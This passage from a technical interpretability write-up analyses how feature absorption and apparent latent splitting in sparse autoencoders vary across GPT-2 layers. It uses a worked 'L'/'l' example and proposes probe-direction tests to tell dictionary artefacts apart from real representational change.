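| 18–25 | 0.082–0.172 | 0.094–0.193 |

The absorption score falls by a factor of four between layers 13 and 14, from 0.134 to 0.033, and more than doubles between layers 17 and 18. Adjacent layers can differ on one measure but not the other. From layer 1 to layer 2, the absorption score barely changes, but full absorption falls from 0.091 to 0.022.

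Independent accidents of training probably don't explain the whole pattern, because the scores stay low for four layers at a time before they jump. L0 is the obvious alternative explanation, but Gupte and colleagues state neither the L0 nor the width of their SAEs. If they used the same SAEs as *Mechanistic Permutability*, L0 can't explain the pattern. In that set, L0 is nearly constant around layers 14 and 18, and it drops sharply from layer 4 to layer 5, which should have raised absorption, but absorption fell.

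Some of the drop at layer 14 could come from how the test counts splits. When a second latent grows just large enough to count as a split, it joins the main latents, and the words it covers no longer count as absorbed. If latents are either fully on or off, each such change lowers the absorbed count by only about 6% of one letter's words. Lowering the average by 0.10 would take nearly two such changes per letter. Gupte and colleagues don't report the number of splits, so we can't check whether this happened.

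### One "L" latent followed by two

Suppose the SAE at layer 8 has one latent for words that begin with "L", uppercase or lowercase, and the SAE at layer 9 has separate latents for "l" and "L". This example has the same form as the published chains that seem to become finer with depth.

Let the state have four numbers, which stand for "L" in either case, small "l" as a unit, capital "L" as a unit, and capital letters in general. At layer 8, "lake" is (3, 0, 0, 0) and "Lake" is (3, 0, 0, 3). If layer 9 leaves both unchanged, an SAE can still describe them exactly in two ways:

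| Dictionary | Active on "lake" | Active on "Lake" | Latents for the whole alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and case separate | "L" | "L" and "capital" | 27 |
| Letter and case combined | small "l" | capital "L" | 52 |

The first dictionary needs fewer latents and the second has a lower L0. If the SAE at layer 9 has a tighter sparsity limit than the one at layer 8, it may well use the second description. Suppose 30% of the "L" words are capitalized. At layer 8, a single latent has an F1 of 1. At layer 9, F1 is 0.82 with one latent and 1 with two, so the test counts this as a split. The linear probe reads the first number at both layers, so it has the same direction and classifies every word correctly.

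The lowercase "l" latent at layer 9 still has the direction of the old "L" latent, but it no longer fires on capitals, where the capital "L" latent now includes the general direction. This split is absorption on a large scale. If only 4% of the "L" words were capitalized, the same two latents would be counted as one, with an absorption rate of 4%. A modest change in absorption can produce an apparent split. If a latent covers 5% of a letter's words at layer 8 and its counterpart covers 7% at layer 9, the count goes from one latent to two, and the absorption rate falls from 5% to zero.

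A real change in the model could be layer 9 beginning to represent the two cases of the letter separately. For example, "Lake" might become (3, 0, 3, 3) and "lake" (3, 3, 0, 0). This wouldn't add new information, because a token's first letter and its case are both fixed from the start.

The probe's accuracy would not reveal this change, because the first number is still 3 for every "L" word and even the old probe would still work. A retrained probe would have a different direction, but a layer can also move a whole feature to a new direction without splitting it. A better test is to train two probes at each layer, one that separates "l" from other lowercase letters and one that separates "L" from other capitals, and compare their directions.

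For the table, a probe's direction is the average state of the "L" words minus the average state of comparable words, leaving out the numbers that stand for other letters.

| | Only the dictionary changes | The model moves the feature | The model separates the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the "L" probe | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Similarity of the "L" probe to the one at layer 8 | 1 | below 1 | 0.80 |
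| Similarity of the "l" and "L" probes, layer 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity of the "l" and "L" probes, layer 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The two probes at layer 9 point in different directions only in the last column. With real data they would never match perfectly, because each is trained on a limited number of words. One would need to measure how similar two probes are when trained on different halves of the same words, and count two directions as different only if their similarity is well below that level.

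### What the same SAEs could still show

The published figures show that changing width or L0 at a single layer is enough to change absorption, and that L0 also affects how many latents a letter has. They also show that absorption can differ greatly between SAEs at neighbouring layers. None of them shows a letter going from one latent to two between neighbouring layers. Chanin and colleagues plot the number of splits against L0, not layer, and don't compare the probes' directions from layer to layer.

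Finding such letters would take a new analysis of existing SAEs. For each pair of neighbouring layers, one would choose two SAEs with the same width and the closest available L0, list the main latents for every letter, and train the separate probes for small and capital letters. Repeating this with a pair deliberately mismatched in L0 would show how many splits that difference creates by itself. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the absorption benchmark took 33 minutes to set up and 26 minutes per 16,000-latent SAE on a single consumer graphics card. Testing one SAE at each of the 26 layers would take about 26 hours if the set-up has to be repeated for every layer.

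The most useful result would be a base rate for how often neighbouring SAEs produce a false refinement. A split between "l" and "L" with no change in the two probes would very probably come from the dictionaries, so the frequency of such splits would indicate that rate. It might not carry over to word meanings, because first-letter features are present on nearly every word, whereas a latent for evidence in court fires rarely, and rare latents are less reproducible.

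It would also be hard to calibrate the "evidence" chain this way, because GPT-2 small performs poorly on spelling tasks. Gupte and colleagues cite a warning in the SAEBench software that its absorption test is reliable only for models with at least two billion parameters. In their first-letter test on GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi included only letters for which the linear probe had an F1 above 0.6.
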